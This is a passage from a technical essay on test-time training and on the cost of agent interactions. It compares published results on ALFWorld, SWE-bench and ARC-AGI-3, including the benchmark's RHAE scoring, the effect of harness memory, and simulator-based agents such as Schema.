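max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

New text has a weight of 1, and a phrase that has already appeared three times has a weight of 1/4.

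On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with a limit of 50 moves, training raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 50.7% to 55.7%. On SWE-bench Lite, where an agent had up to 150 calls to fix a software problem, a 27-billion-parameter model went from 57.8% to 62.7%. Training made the runs take 1.9 times as long but used no additional interactions. A second attempt at every task would add about as much time and would double the interaction limit.

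The gains over no training are larger than the variation between the three runs of each experiment. The benefit of down-weighting repetition is less certain, because training on the model's own text without it scored 53.1%, and the difference of 2.6 points is about the size of the statistical error. The best kind of training text also differed between models, and the researchers identified it only after trying all three kinds.

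Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether adding a summary to the prompt worked as well as training on it. The prompt summary gave 49.3%, slightly below the score without any summary, while training on the same kind of summary gave 54.3%. Training did little for the weakest model, which rarely won with or without it. Training seems to keep a competent agent on track in a long run more than it teaches the agent anything new.

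### Sessions with a person

For tasks such as writing or design, no program can check the result, and the user often can't state all the requirements in advance. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each worked with an agent on 20 tasks. Half wrote abstracts for research papers and half made charts. They could message the agent, change its plan, edit its files directly and correct a list of criteria for the result.

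For ten of these people, the system trained the agent's weights after each session. It used a pair of examples from the session, the agent's first version and the version the person finally accepted, and made the accepted version more likely relative to the first. For another ten, the system wrote notes and procedures into the prompt instead. The last ten worked with an agent that did not adapt.

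The score is the share of the person's final criteria that the agent's first version met, before the person had said anything about that task.

| Adaptation | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after | Charts, before | Charts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 82.8% | 86.5% | 69.0% | 81.1% |
| Notes in the prompt | 81.7% | 85.4% | 77.0% | 86.9% |

"Before" is the unadapted agent's score on the same tasks. The gain of 12.1 points on charts is a relative improvement of 17.5%, although the paper's abstract gives 20.9%. Only five people used each method on each kind of task, and the starting scores differ, so the results don't show which method adapts better. The agents with trained weights had shorter prompts, so they read 63% fewer tokens than those with notes when writing abstracts and 88% fewer when making charts. The difference in cost would be smaller with prompt caching, because the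 notes stay the same throughout a session.

A person's corrections also give the model examples that it might never produce itself. With reinforcement learning on the criteria alone, the agent's versions stayed at scores of 30 to 40%, because it rarely produced a good one to learn from. A person's edited final version supplies a good example, but the budget must then include that person's time. At 15 minutes each, 20 sessions take five hours, and five hours of most professionals' time costs more than the computing.

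### Deciding when to train

Each of these methods helps on some tasks and can hurt performance on others. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, therefore trained a model to decide when training is worthwhile. For each question, the model can answer directly, load an adapter trained on an earlier question, or train a new one with any of five methods, including TTRL and training on worked examples. It can also set a question aside until enough similar ones arrive, because TTRL needs at least 16 in this system.

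The reward for each decision is

(U − U₀) − λ(C − C₀)

U is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and C is the amount of compute used. U₀ and C₀ are the same quantities for a direct answer. The constant λ sets how valuable a correct answer must be for training to be worthwhile. The full version also subtracts a small penalty for invalid actions.

On 176 test questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 25.6% correctly without training and 51.0% with the learned policy. Always using TTRL gave 33.5%, and always using SEAL, which trains the model on its own rewriting of a text, gave 24.8%. Over three runs, the policy turned 141 wrong answers into right ones and 7 right answers into wrong ones. For 100 questions it reused existing adapters, which corrected 61 answers and made one right answer wrong.

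The test makes the gain look larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately chose questions that training could help with. These make up about 65% of their data. By comparison, one of their methods gave a large gain on only 7% of the problems in a standard mathematics set. Suppose training takes as much compute as 1,000 direct answers. Each additional correct answer would then take as much compute as about 1,540 direct answers if training corrects the answer in 65% of cases, and about 14,300 if it does so in 7%.

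The other feature is that the system removes a document before asking questions about it, so the model has to rely on its weights. These questions make up 35 of the 176. The untrained model got only 4% of the questions about short passages right. In practice, a user would usually leave the passage in the prompt.

With a high λ, the policy answered directly 40% of the time instead of 12%, and it used 36% less compute for training. Moderate values saved about 30% and gave slightly better answers, presumably because the policy stopped training where it didn't help. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the compute used. A method that uses as much compute as 999 direct answers gets three times the penalty of one that uses as much as nine, even though it uses 111 times the compute.

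### The methods compared

| Work | Training signal | Attempts or interactions | Weight access needed? | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Solved examples in the task | None before the final answer | Yes, one adapter per puzzle | 18.3% to 47.1% on ARC, including voting |
| Zuo and colleagues | Majority vote | 640 to 5,120 attempts per question | Yes, one model for all questions | 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME |
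| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages | Hundreds to thousands of attempts | Yes, an update after every 16 attempts | 53.2% against 41.5% for best-of-k on very hard problems |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Text of the current run | One run of up to 50 moves or 150 calls | Yes, one adapter per run | 50.7% to 55.7% on ALFWorld, 57.8% to 62.7% on SWE-bench Lite |
| Wang, Gandhi and colleagues | A person's corrections | 20 sessions per person | Yes, one adapter per person | 82.8% to 86.5% on abstracts, 69.0% to 81.1% on charts |
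| Lu and Kankanhalli | Depends on the method chosen | At most one training run per question | Yes, a library of adapters | 25.6% to 51.0% on selected questions |

The gains aren't comparable across rows, because the models and tasks differ. The third column varies far more than the others. Weights can adapt within one run or a few dozen sessions if the task supplies examples, informative text or a person's corrections. When the model has to find the solution itself, it still needs hundreds or thousands of attempts.

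### What it costs to keep separate weights for each task

Storage is the least demanding requirement. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An adapter with 1% as many weights takes up 160 megabytes, so adapters for 1,000 tasks take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A system that discards each adapter after use needs to store only a few at a time.

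To run many adapters at once, Wang, Hao and colleagues keep one copy of the frozen model in memory and share it among 16 runs, each with its own adapter. Separate GPUs train the adapters and swap in each new one in less than a tenth of a second. A set of 140 games took 28 minutes this way, compared with 15 minutes without training and more than three hours when the games ran one at a time. Training therefore made the set take 1.9 times as long, and it raises the cost by more than that because it needs extra GPUs.

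Changing the weights during a run also makes prompt caching less effective. The cache stores results computed with the old weights, so after each update the system should process the whole record again. In the earlier example of a 100-turn run, 203,000 tokens need full processing with a normal cache. Updating the weights every five turns raises this to about 2.2 million.

The user may also have to wait for the first answer. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), test-time training on an ARC puzzle took an average of 51 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Preparing the model for such puzzles had already taken 98 hours on a data-centre GPU, which adds about 15 minutes of computation per puzzle if spread over 400 puzzles. A minute's delay hardly matters for a research problem but would annoy someone in a conversation. Training between sessions, as in the study with human users, avoids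 the wait.

The biggest limit is still that customers mostly can't train the strongest commercial models. The experiments in the table all used open models with at most 35 billion parameters. In the software tests by Wang, Hao and colleagues, training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 35.6% to 38.4%, but the 27-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% without training, so switching to the larger model helped far more.

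## When does the number of interactions matter?

TTT-Discover can make 25,600 attempts because each one produces a program that runs on a rented computer. Nothing breaks when a program fails, and the next one starts on a clean machine. An agent that tests its ideas on customers, machinery or living cells has neither advantage, so the number of times it acts can matter more than the amount of computation it uses for each action.

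### What makes interactions scarce

The number of interactions most often matters because the environment is slow. A model writes a program in a minute or two, but a test suite may take ten minutes, a chemical reaction a day, and a field of wheat a season. Waiting uses no tokens, but it limits how much the agent can find out before a deadline.

An environment may also charge for interactions or limit their number. For example, a database might charge a dollar per query, and a web service might allow 1,000 requests a day. An agent with more money can make more database queries, but it still can't exceed the web service's daily limit.

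Some actions are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, so their cost should include the damage they might do. If one action in 1,000 does $100 of harm, the expected cost is ten cents per action. When the worst outcome is ruinous, this average is a poor guide, and it is safer to require a person's approval for the dangerous actions.

Even harmless interactions are limited in number if nobody can reset the environment. ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small games with unstated rules, needs human players who are new to each game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each participant had a single attempt at each game, after which they were no longer a first-time player of it.

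Interactions can also be scarce only because a benchmark counts them. A move in ARC-AGI-3 costs almost nothing to run, but each unnecessary move lowers the score. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation wanted its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. At 1,000 frames per second and one frame per move, a million moves would take about 17 minutes and cost about ten cents in OpenAI's four-gigabyte container.

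If interactions weren't counted, these games would be a good example of an environment where they are plentiful. A harness with its own copy of the game engine could save the position before a risky move, restore it afterwards, and run many copies at once. Random play wins the first level of the game LS20 once in 355 tries, so a program with no understanding of the game would soon pass the level.

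### Thinking against acting

The cost of a run has a simple form if the agent thinks before every interaction:

total cost = N × (t + i)

N is the number of interactions, t is the average cost of thinking before each one, and i is the cost of the interaction itself, including fees, delay and expected damage.

Suppose a careful agent solves a task in 100 interactions, with 50 cents of thinking before each. A quick agent needs 3,000 interactions but thinks for only one cent each time. If interactions are free, the careful agent costs $50 and the quick one $30. The two cost the same when

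100 × (0.50 + i) = 3,000 × (0.01 + i)

which gives i = 20/2,900, or about 0.7 cents. Above that price the careful agent is cheaper.

| Cost per interaction | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $50 | $30 |
| 0.7 cents | $50.70 | $51 |
| 10 cents | $60 | $330 |
| $1 | $150 | $3,030 |
| $10 | $1,050 | $30,030 |

The threshold is so low because the careful agent spends only $20 more on thinking and avoids 2,900 interactions.

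The same formula works for time. If the careful agent thinks for a minute before each interaction and the quick one for a second, the careful agent finishes first when each interaction takes longer than about a second. If each interaction takes a minute, the careful agent needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the quick one needs almost 51 hours.

Both agents always succeed in this example. If they sometimes fail, it is better to compare their cost per success, which can be lower for the careful agent even when interactions are free. If the careful agent succeeded 90% of the time and the quick one 45%, each success would cost about $56 with the careful agent and $67 with the quick one.

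Thinking saves interactions only when the agent already has information to think about. In an ARC-AGI-3 game that uses clicks, the agent can click any of 4,096 cells. An agent that tries them in turn may need thousands of moves, while one that notices a few button-like shapes and clicks only those may need five. But if the agent has no information about what a key does, it learns more by pressing the key once than by any amount of reasoning.

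### 25,600 attempts in a slower environment

If each TTT-Discover attempt took one minute in the environment, a run would take 17.8 days with the attempts made one after another. The 512 attempts in a batch don't depend on each other, so running them in 512 copies of the environment would cut this to 50 minutes. Software environments are easy to copy, but a laboratory with four machines would need about four and a half days.

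Copies don't help if each attempt costs a dollar. The environment would then cost $25,600, and the $500 for training would be less than 2% of the total. Even at two cents per attempt, the environment would cost about as much as the training.

Methods that make fewer attempts gain most when each attempt has a price. On the packing problem, Jiang and colleagues' trained adviser came within half a point of TTT-Discover's score. It made 3,840 attempts for about $120, while TTT-Discover made 25,600 for $283. If every attempt cost an additional dollar, the totals would be $3,960 for the adviser and $25,883 for TTT-Discover.

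### Paying people to play

ARC Prize faced costs of this kind when it developed its games, because only testing with people can show whether people are able to solve a game. A computer can quickly check whether a game crashes or whether random play can win it, and the developers ran up to a million random moves per test.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants were paid $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They tried about nine games per session, so one attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. Testing a game with ten people therefore cost about $128, not counting bonuses, rent and staff.

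The delay between sessions mattered too. For the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had tested hundreds of people at a time, in sessions two to three months apart. For ARC-AGI-3 it held smaller sessions three days a week, so that developers could revise games sooner. It recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135 games.

Suppose an AI system designed the games and used these tests as its verifier. Testing 25,600 versions on ten people each would cost about $3.3 million, and even one person per version would cost $327,000. The system should therefore think much longer about each version and use automated checks to reject bad ones before anyone plays them.

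### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. About 7% fewer actions than the baseline are enough to reach the maximum. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation put the maximum at 1.15.)

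Later levels weigh more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that takes twice the human count throughout scores 25%. If it does so only on the last level and earns 1.15 on the others, it scores

(10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 85%

If the slow level is the first one instead, the average comes to 109%, which counts as 100%. Uncompleted levels score zero, and they also lower the maximum score for the whole game. An agent that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 66.7%, however few moves it makes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

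### Whose moves set the baseline

ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first try at the game. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle values.

The original rules were stricter. The second-best player set the baseline, and scores were capped at 100% per level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026, after users had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games.

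It gave two reasons. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, and the second-best player might have been lucky. Second, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because strong results on the other levels couldn't make up for the weak one. In the example above, the agent that is slow only on the last level scores 85%, but would have scored 75% under the old maximum. The changes raised overall scores by about half a percentage point.

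The baseline is still higher than a typical tester's performance, because it excludes people who gave up on a level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means at least two people finished each one. People finished 145 of the 342 recorded plays of the public games, or 42%. Only two of the twelve people who played the game sp80 finished it, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for its last level, which has the greatest weight.

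### Objections to the squared penalty

Squaring can rank a slow agent that completes a whole game below one that completes only a small part of it. An agent that completes all five levels with four times as many interactions as a human scores 6.25%, while one that completes only the easy first level, with as many interactions as a human, scores 6.7%.

ARC Prize replies that the benchmark measures how quickly an agent learns, and that an agent that blindly tries many options hasn't learned much. Without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would earn half the credit, which the foundation considers too generous to separate near-human play from much worse play. This explains the penalty but not why its exponent should be two. Cubing would reduce the same agent's score to 12.5%, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one exponent over the other.

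The limit of five times the human count adds to the penalty, because an agent that reaches it on one level can't play the later ones. ARC Prize imposes the limit to save money and expects it to have a negligible effect on scores, since a level that takes so many moves would earn at most 4%, but this accounts only for the points lost on that level. Suppose an agent needs six times the human count on level 1 and would then match people on the other four. The limit would reduce its score from about 94% to zero.

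RHAE also gives every move the same weight. ARC Prize deliberately uses the action count as a stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. But a move that loses a life counts the same as one that only reveals information, and hours of thinking don't affect the score. The leaderboard partly makes up for this by showing the cost of each run separately.

Another complaint is about the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that models do best when they remember their earlier work, but The Decoder reports that the harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had already argued that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special help with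 games that ordinary people can solve without any.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long sessions. The table gives the score and total cost on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

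| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

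On the standard harness, maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored far higher. With the adapter, each increase in effort lowered the cost, for a total reduction of 26%. More thinking per request normally makes a run more expensive, so the model must have saved tokens elsewhere. Most likely, it planned its moves better and so needed fewer moves and fewer requests.

Memory had a larger effect than reasoning effort. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter lets the model reuse conclusions instead of writing them down or working them out again. Across all effort settings and both sets of games, Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses in 167 cases. In those cases, the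 adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely at the launch. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize published action counts for one of the twelve runs, at maximum effort with the adapter. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes help explain how. In one game it listed three changes it would make to two coloured mechanisms, in order. Elsewhere it recorded each control's coordinates and effect, so it didn't have to rediscover them.

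The foundation now says that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. If its current description is right, most of the points a strong model loses on the standard harness probably come from levels it never completes, and the squared penalty matters less than it did for earlier systems.

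Astra took few actions, but its run cost about $315 per game, compared with $12.78 for a human tester's attempt. If a game took a person 300 actions and Astra 150, Astra would be cheaper only if each action added more than about $2 to the cost. This comparison slightly favours the human testers, because the $12.78 leaves out bonuses and many of their attempts failed.

### What the total cost leaves out

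The total cost of 55 games isn't enough to work out how many moves an agent made or how much it thought before each one. A $300 game could involve 100 moves at $3 each or 3,000 at ten cents. Both could get the same score, because any low enough number of moves earns the maximum, and an agent can complete some levels efficiently while failing others.

A low action total can mean that an agent solved games efficiently or that it failed early. Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 50 actions each. An agent that never gets past level 1 stops after 250 actions and scores zero. An agent that matches the baseline on all five levels also takes 250 actions, but scores 100%.

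This may be why low effort on the standard harness cost less than medium effort and why, contrary to the general pattern, it scored worse than no reasoning at all. But each setting has only one published result, so chance may also have contributed. We could tell how far thinking replaced acting if ARC Prize published the number of moves and the tokens per move for each level at every effort setting, with completed and failed levels reported separately.

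### Scores in December 2026

Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March. The best score is now 100%, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for three models on the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model.

| Model | Standard harness | Listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
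| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The listed scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those Faisal reports for runs with an adapter. Claude Fable 5.2's listed score is so far above its score on the standard harness that it probably comes from an adapter too. Fable leads on the standard harness, so the ranking depends on how much help the models get with memory. The winner of this year's offline contest, which had a fixed compute limit, scored 72.56%.

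Success on static puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in October but only 5.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher than Inkling on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but reached 72.4% on the games. Some of this gap may be due to different harnesses.

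With an adapter, RHAE can no longer distinguish between the best models. An agent scores 100% whether it takes half as many actions as a human on every level or a tenth as many. Where each action costs money, the agent that takes a tenth as many would still be much cheaper to use.

### What cheaper tokens change

When tokens get cheaper, thinking costs less, but an interaction often costs the same. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall performance at about 15% of the cost per task. If the cost of thinking fell to 15% of its original level for both the careful agent and the quick one, thinking before each interaction would cost 7.5 cents for the careful agent and 0.15 cents for the quick one. The careful agent would then become the better choice at 0.1 cents per interaction instead of 0.7 cents.

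At half a cent per interaction, the quick agent used to be cheaper, at $45 against the careful agent's $50.50. With the cheaper tokens, the quick agent costs $19.50 and the careful agent costs $8. At a dollar per interaction, the careful agent's total falls from $150 to $107.50, and interactions make up 93% of the new total. Further cuts in token prices could save at most $7.50, whereas halving the number of interactions would save at least $50.

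The argument assumes that interactions don't become cheaper or faster as token prices fall. Lower token prices won't reduce a tester's hourly pay or shorten a chemical reaction, but they may reduce the fee for a service that itself runs on a language model.

An agent may also be able to replace real interactions with simulated ones, as Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, does when it plans inside a program of the game's rules. The cost becomes

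real interactions × (t + i) + cost of building and running the simulator

ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it gave GPT-6 Astra a harness that could run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. An agent working this way can try 10,000 moves in simulation while making only a hundred in the real environment, so cheaper computing makes real interactions less of a constraint.

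How far ahead an agent can plan in a simulator depends on the simulator's accuracy. If it predicts each move correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, a plan of 20 moves has an 82% chance of working as predicted, and a plan of 100 moves has a 37% chance. The agent therefore has to check its plans against the real environment regularly. Searching through many plans makes the problem worse, because the search tends to select plans that look good only because of simulator errors.

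ARC-AGI-3's games are unusually easy to simulate because their rules are deterministic, so one observation can be enough to learn what a move does in a given position. Customers and living cells are less predictable. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a new message gets replies from 60% of customers instead of the usual 50%. It needs to send about 200 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A simulator can't show whether the new message works better unless its builder already has comparable data.

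## Can an agent learn a task in few interactions without changing its weights?

An agent can replace interactions with thinking only if it keeps what it found out in earlier interactions. When the model's weights are frozen, the harness has to carry that information forward, and the agent must rediscover anything that is lost.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter. The table gives its scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games at maximum effort, measured by RHAE, which rewards finishing in few moves. OpenAI measured the first two scores, Zeng and colleagues measured the next two, and Rodionov (2026) measured the last in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*.

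| What the model could draw on | Score |
|---|---|
| Recent moves and brief notes (official harness, July 2026) | 13.3% |
| Its own earlier reasoning, with summaries of older turns | 38.3% |
| Files, notes and code (Codex, OpenAI's coding agent) | 62.3% |
| A tested program of the game's rules (Schema) | 96.7% |
| A tested program of the game's rules (Rodionov's agent) | About 99% |

The weights are the same in every row. The tools and move limits differ too, so memory alone doesn't explain every gap.

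### What to carry forward, and what it costs

The simplest approach is to keep the raw history. An ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models use about one token per cell, so 100 frames take up about 410,000 tokens. A context of 175,000 tokens holds only 42 frames. If the harness stores the history in a file instead, only the parts the agent looks up take up context.

Notes are much shorter, and their cost depends on how often the model rewrites them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, rereading 2,000 tokens of notes from the cache 100 times costs $0.08, while rewriting them 100 times costs $8.

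A program costs an agent much more to write than to run. At ten tokens per line, writing 1,000 lines once on Astra costs 40 cents, though debugging can cost many times that. The agent can then simulate 10,000 moves using only the tokens needed to start the program and read its result.

| Carried forward | Size | Where the tokens go |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history in the prompt | 410,000 tokens per 100 frames | Rereading at every turn |
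| Raw history in a file | No practical limit | Searches and the passages they return |
| The model's own reasoning | Often thousands of tokens per turn | Rereading, offset by less new reasoning |
| Summarised notes | A few thousand tokens | Writing and revising them |
| Tested hypotheses | A short list | Extra model calls, and sometimes extra interactions |
| A revised prompt | A few thousand tokens | Trial attempts with each revision |
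| A program of the rules | About 10,000 tokens per 1,000 lines | Writing and debugging |

### Keeping the model's reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with ARC-AGI-3 to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move, and in long games it no longer had the record of the earliest moves.

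OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

Retaining reasoning makes the prompt longer but can still reduce the total cost, because cached input is much cheaper than output. Suppose a model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning per move when it starts afresh, but 1,000 when its earlier reasoning is in the prompt. Over 100 moves on GPT-6.2 Astra, retaining the reasoning cuts the output cost from $24 to $4 and adds about $3 for storing and rereading it.

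OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in its own products. ARC Prize values its standard harness because it is fair to different providers and lets the model decide what to write down. Researchers also can't read the reasoning that the provider's version preserves. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but accepted different settings if providers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

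The provider's harness is more useful for someone choosing a model for real work, since it is closer to what they will use. The common harness is better for finding out how well models manage their own memory. With either harness, scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of games. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Zeng and colleagues list the 30.2% as a score on the semi-private games. With the official harness, Sol scored 7.8% on those games and 13.3% on the public ones, so The Decoder's comparison doesn't show that Sol was ahead.

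### A full log against the agent's own notes

An agent that takes notes has to decide what to keep before it understands the game. A complete record avoids this problem because the agent can go back to a move whose importance it didn't see at the time. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a harness that appends every move, plan and frame to a text file, which a coding agent searches with programs. The comparison agent had the same tools and could save any notes, but had no automatic log.

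Over five runs with GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 moves per game, the agent averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. When the researchers deleted all the agent's own files after every call, the score with the log hardly changed, at 40.7%, while the score without it fell to 19.9%. The agent's notes helped when it had no log, but much less than the log did, and they added almost nothing when it had one.

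The log helped only agents that could search it or run code. An agent that could only open the file scored 23.1%, no better than an agent with no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%.

This setup cost about $35 per game. Fox and colleagues also compacted the context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, which cut the tokens the model read per game from 46.4 million to 24.3 million. The cost fell by only 3%, because less of the input came from the cache and the model wrote about twice as much. The score didn't fall, since the log still held everything the summaries left out.

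### Sensi's 32 actions

Sensi, which Arjmandi designed for settings where interactions are scarce, carries forward hypotheses that a judge has approved. In the first version, one model call compared frames and kept lists of guesses and confirmed facts, and another chose a move from those lists. This version won two levels of the game LS20 using ChatGPT 5.1. On the third level it stopped updating its lists and repeated single moves for more than 100 turns.

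The second version follows a learning plan with three items: what each action does, how actions affect the player's energy, and how to win. The agent works on one item at a time. A separate model call scores the agent's understanding from 1 to 10, using a marking scheme that another call has written. Once the score reaches 8, the agent's findings are included as established facts in all later prompts, and the agent moves on to the next item.

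Sensi finished this plan in about 32 actions. Arjmandi divides the 1,600 to 3,000 reported for an agent from the company Symbolica by that number to get a 50- to 94-fold gain in efficiency, but the two counts measure different things. Sensi's count stops when its judge's criteria are met, so a more lenient judge would lower it without the agent learning anything more. Symbolica's is the number of interactions its agent reportedly needed to build a working model of a game, and nobody ran the two systems under the same conditions. Symbolica's agent also solves levels, and Fox and colleagues put its score on the public games at 39.0% with Claude Opus 4.6. The second version of Sensi won no levels, so its 32 actions don't show how many it would need to win one.

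An agent can also use a lot of computation in few interactions. Each turn of Sensi takes up to five model calls: one to describe what changed between frames, one to write the marking scheme, one to score the agent's understanding, one to update the lists and one to choose a move. The marking scheme is written only once per item, so 32 actions covering three items take at most 4 × 32 + 3 = 131 calls. The extra calls would be worthwhile wherever saving an interaction matters more than saving a few model calls, provided the agent learned the right things.

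The agent didn't learn the task, because nothing corrected its misreadings of the screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which handled all five calls, might describe a move to the left as a move to the right, or the energy display as a decorative border. The judge received the rules that the agent based on these descriptions but not the frames, so it could check only whether the rules were consistent with each other. They were, so the agent treated false rules as facts and based its next lessons on them.

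Arjmandi replies that the learning method worked as designed and the fault lies in perception, much as a sorting algorithm can be correct even if its comparison function has a bug. If so, better vision or an exact pixel comparison would fix the problem. Perception is the easiest part to repair, because the frames arrive as grids of numbers and a few lines of code can list every cell that changed.

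But the judge is also part of the problem, because it never sees the game. The agent could misinterpret even a correct list of changed cells, and the judge would be just as likely to approve the wrong interpretation. Making the agent predict each frame before it moved would have been a better test, and it would have taken no extra interactions. The first version's two wins are not conclusive, since it used a different model. One of its 15 "correct" facts is also hard to reconcile with other accounts of LS20. Sensi lists as correct that collecting all the stars completes a level, while Zeng and colleagues describe later levels in which the player has to bring a symbol of the right shape and colour to a goal.

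### Writing the rules as a program

Schema, Zeng and colleagues' harness, tests every rule by prediction. The agent's program takes the current frame and a move and returns the next frame. The agent can replay past moves through the program, or use it to search for moves that finish the level or lead to a spot where it can test an uncertain rule. The harness then plays those moves one at a time, compares each new frame with the prediction, and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. The plan needs no model calls as long as the predictions hold, so an accurate program saves tokens as well as interactions.

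Zeng and colleagues give an example from DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. The agent can ask whether a string of letters satisfies the rule, and then has to classify eight new strings, losing a life for each mistake. The game accepted "a", so the agent first wrote a rule that strings must end in "a". When the game rejected "ba", the agent added that they must also start with "a". But the game accepted "ac", which ruled this out. The agent then tried the rule that a string needs more a's than b's, which correctly predicted the answers for "baa", "abba" and "cad". After 12 practice questions, it classified all eight new strings correctly.

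On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Schema did far better than the same models in their ordinary coding harnesses.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Games finished | Moves in Schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 of 25 | 11,098 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 | 9,835 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 | 12,250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 | 10,714 |

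The human baseline for all 183 levels is 17,135 moves. Fable 5 needed 57% of that, or about 54 moves per level, and beat the baseline on 163 levels. (For games that a model didn't finish, the table counts moves only up to the last level it completed.)

An earlier release of Schema, in July, reached 99% by combining two models. It ran every game with Opus 4.8, reran those that scored below 80% with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the better result. In the later paper, each model runs separately and Fable 5 alone scores 99.2%, so the reruns don't explain the high score. But both results are for the easier public games.

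Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human move counts.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
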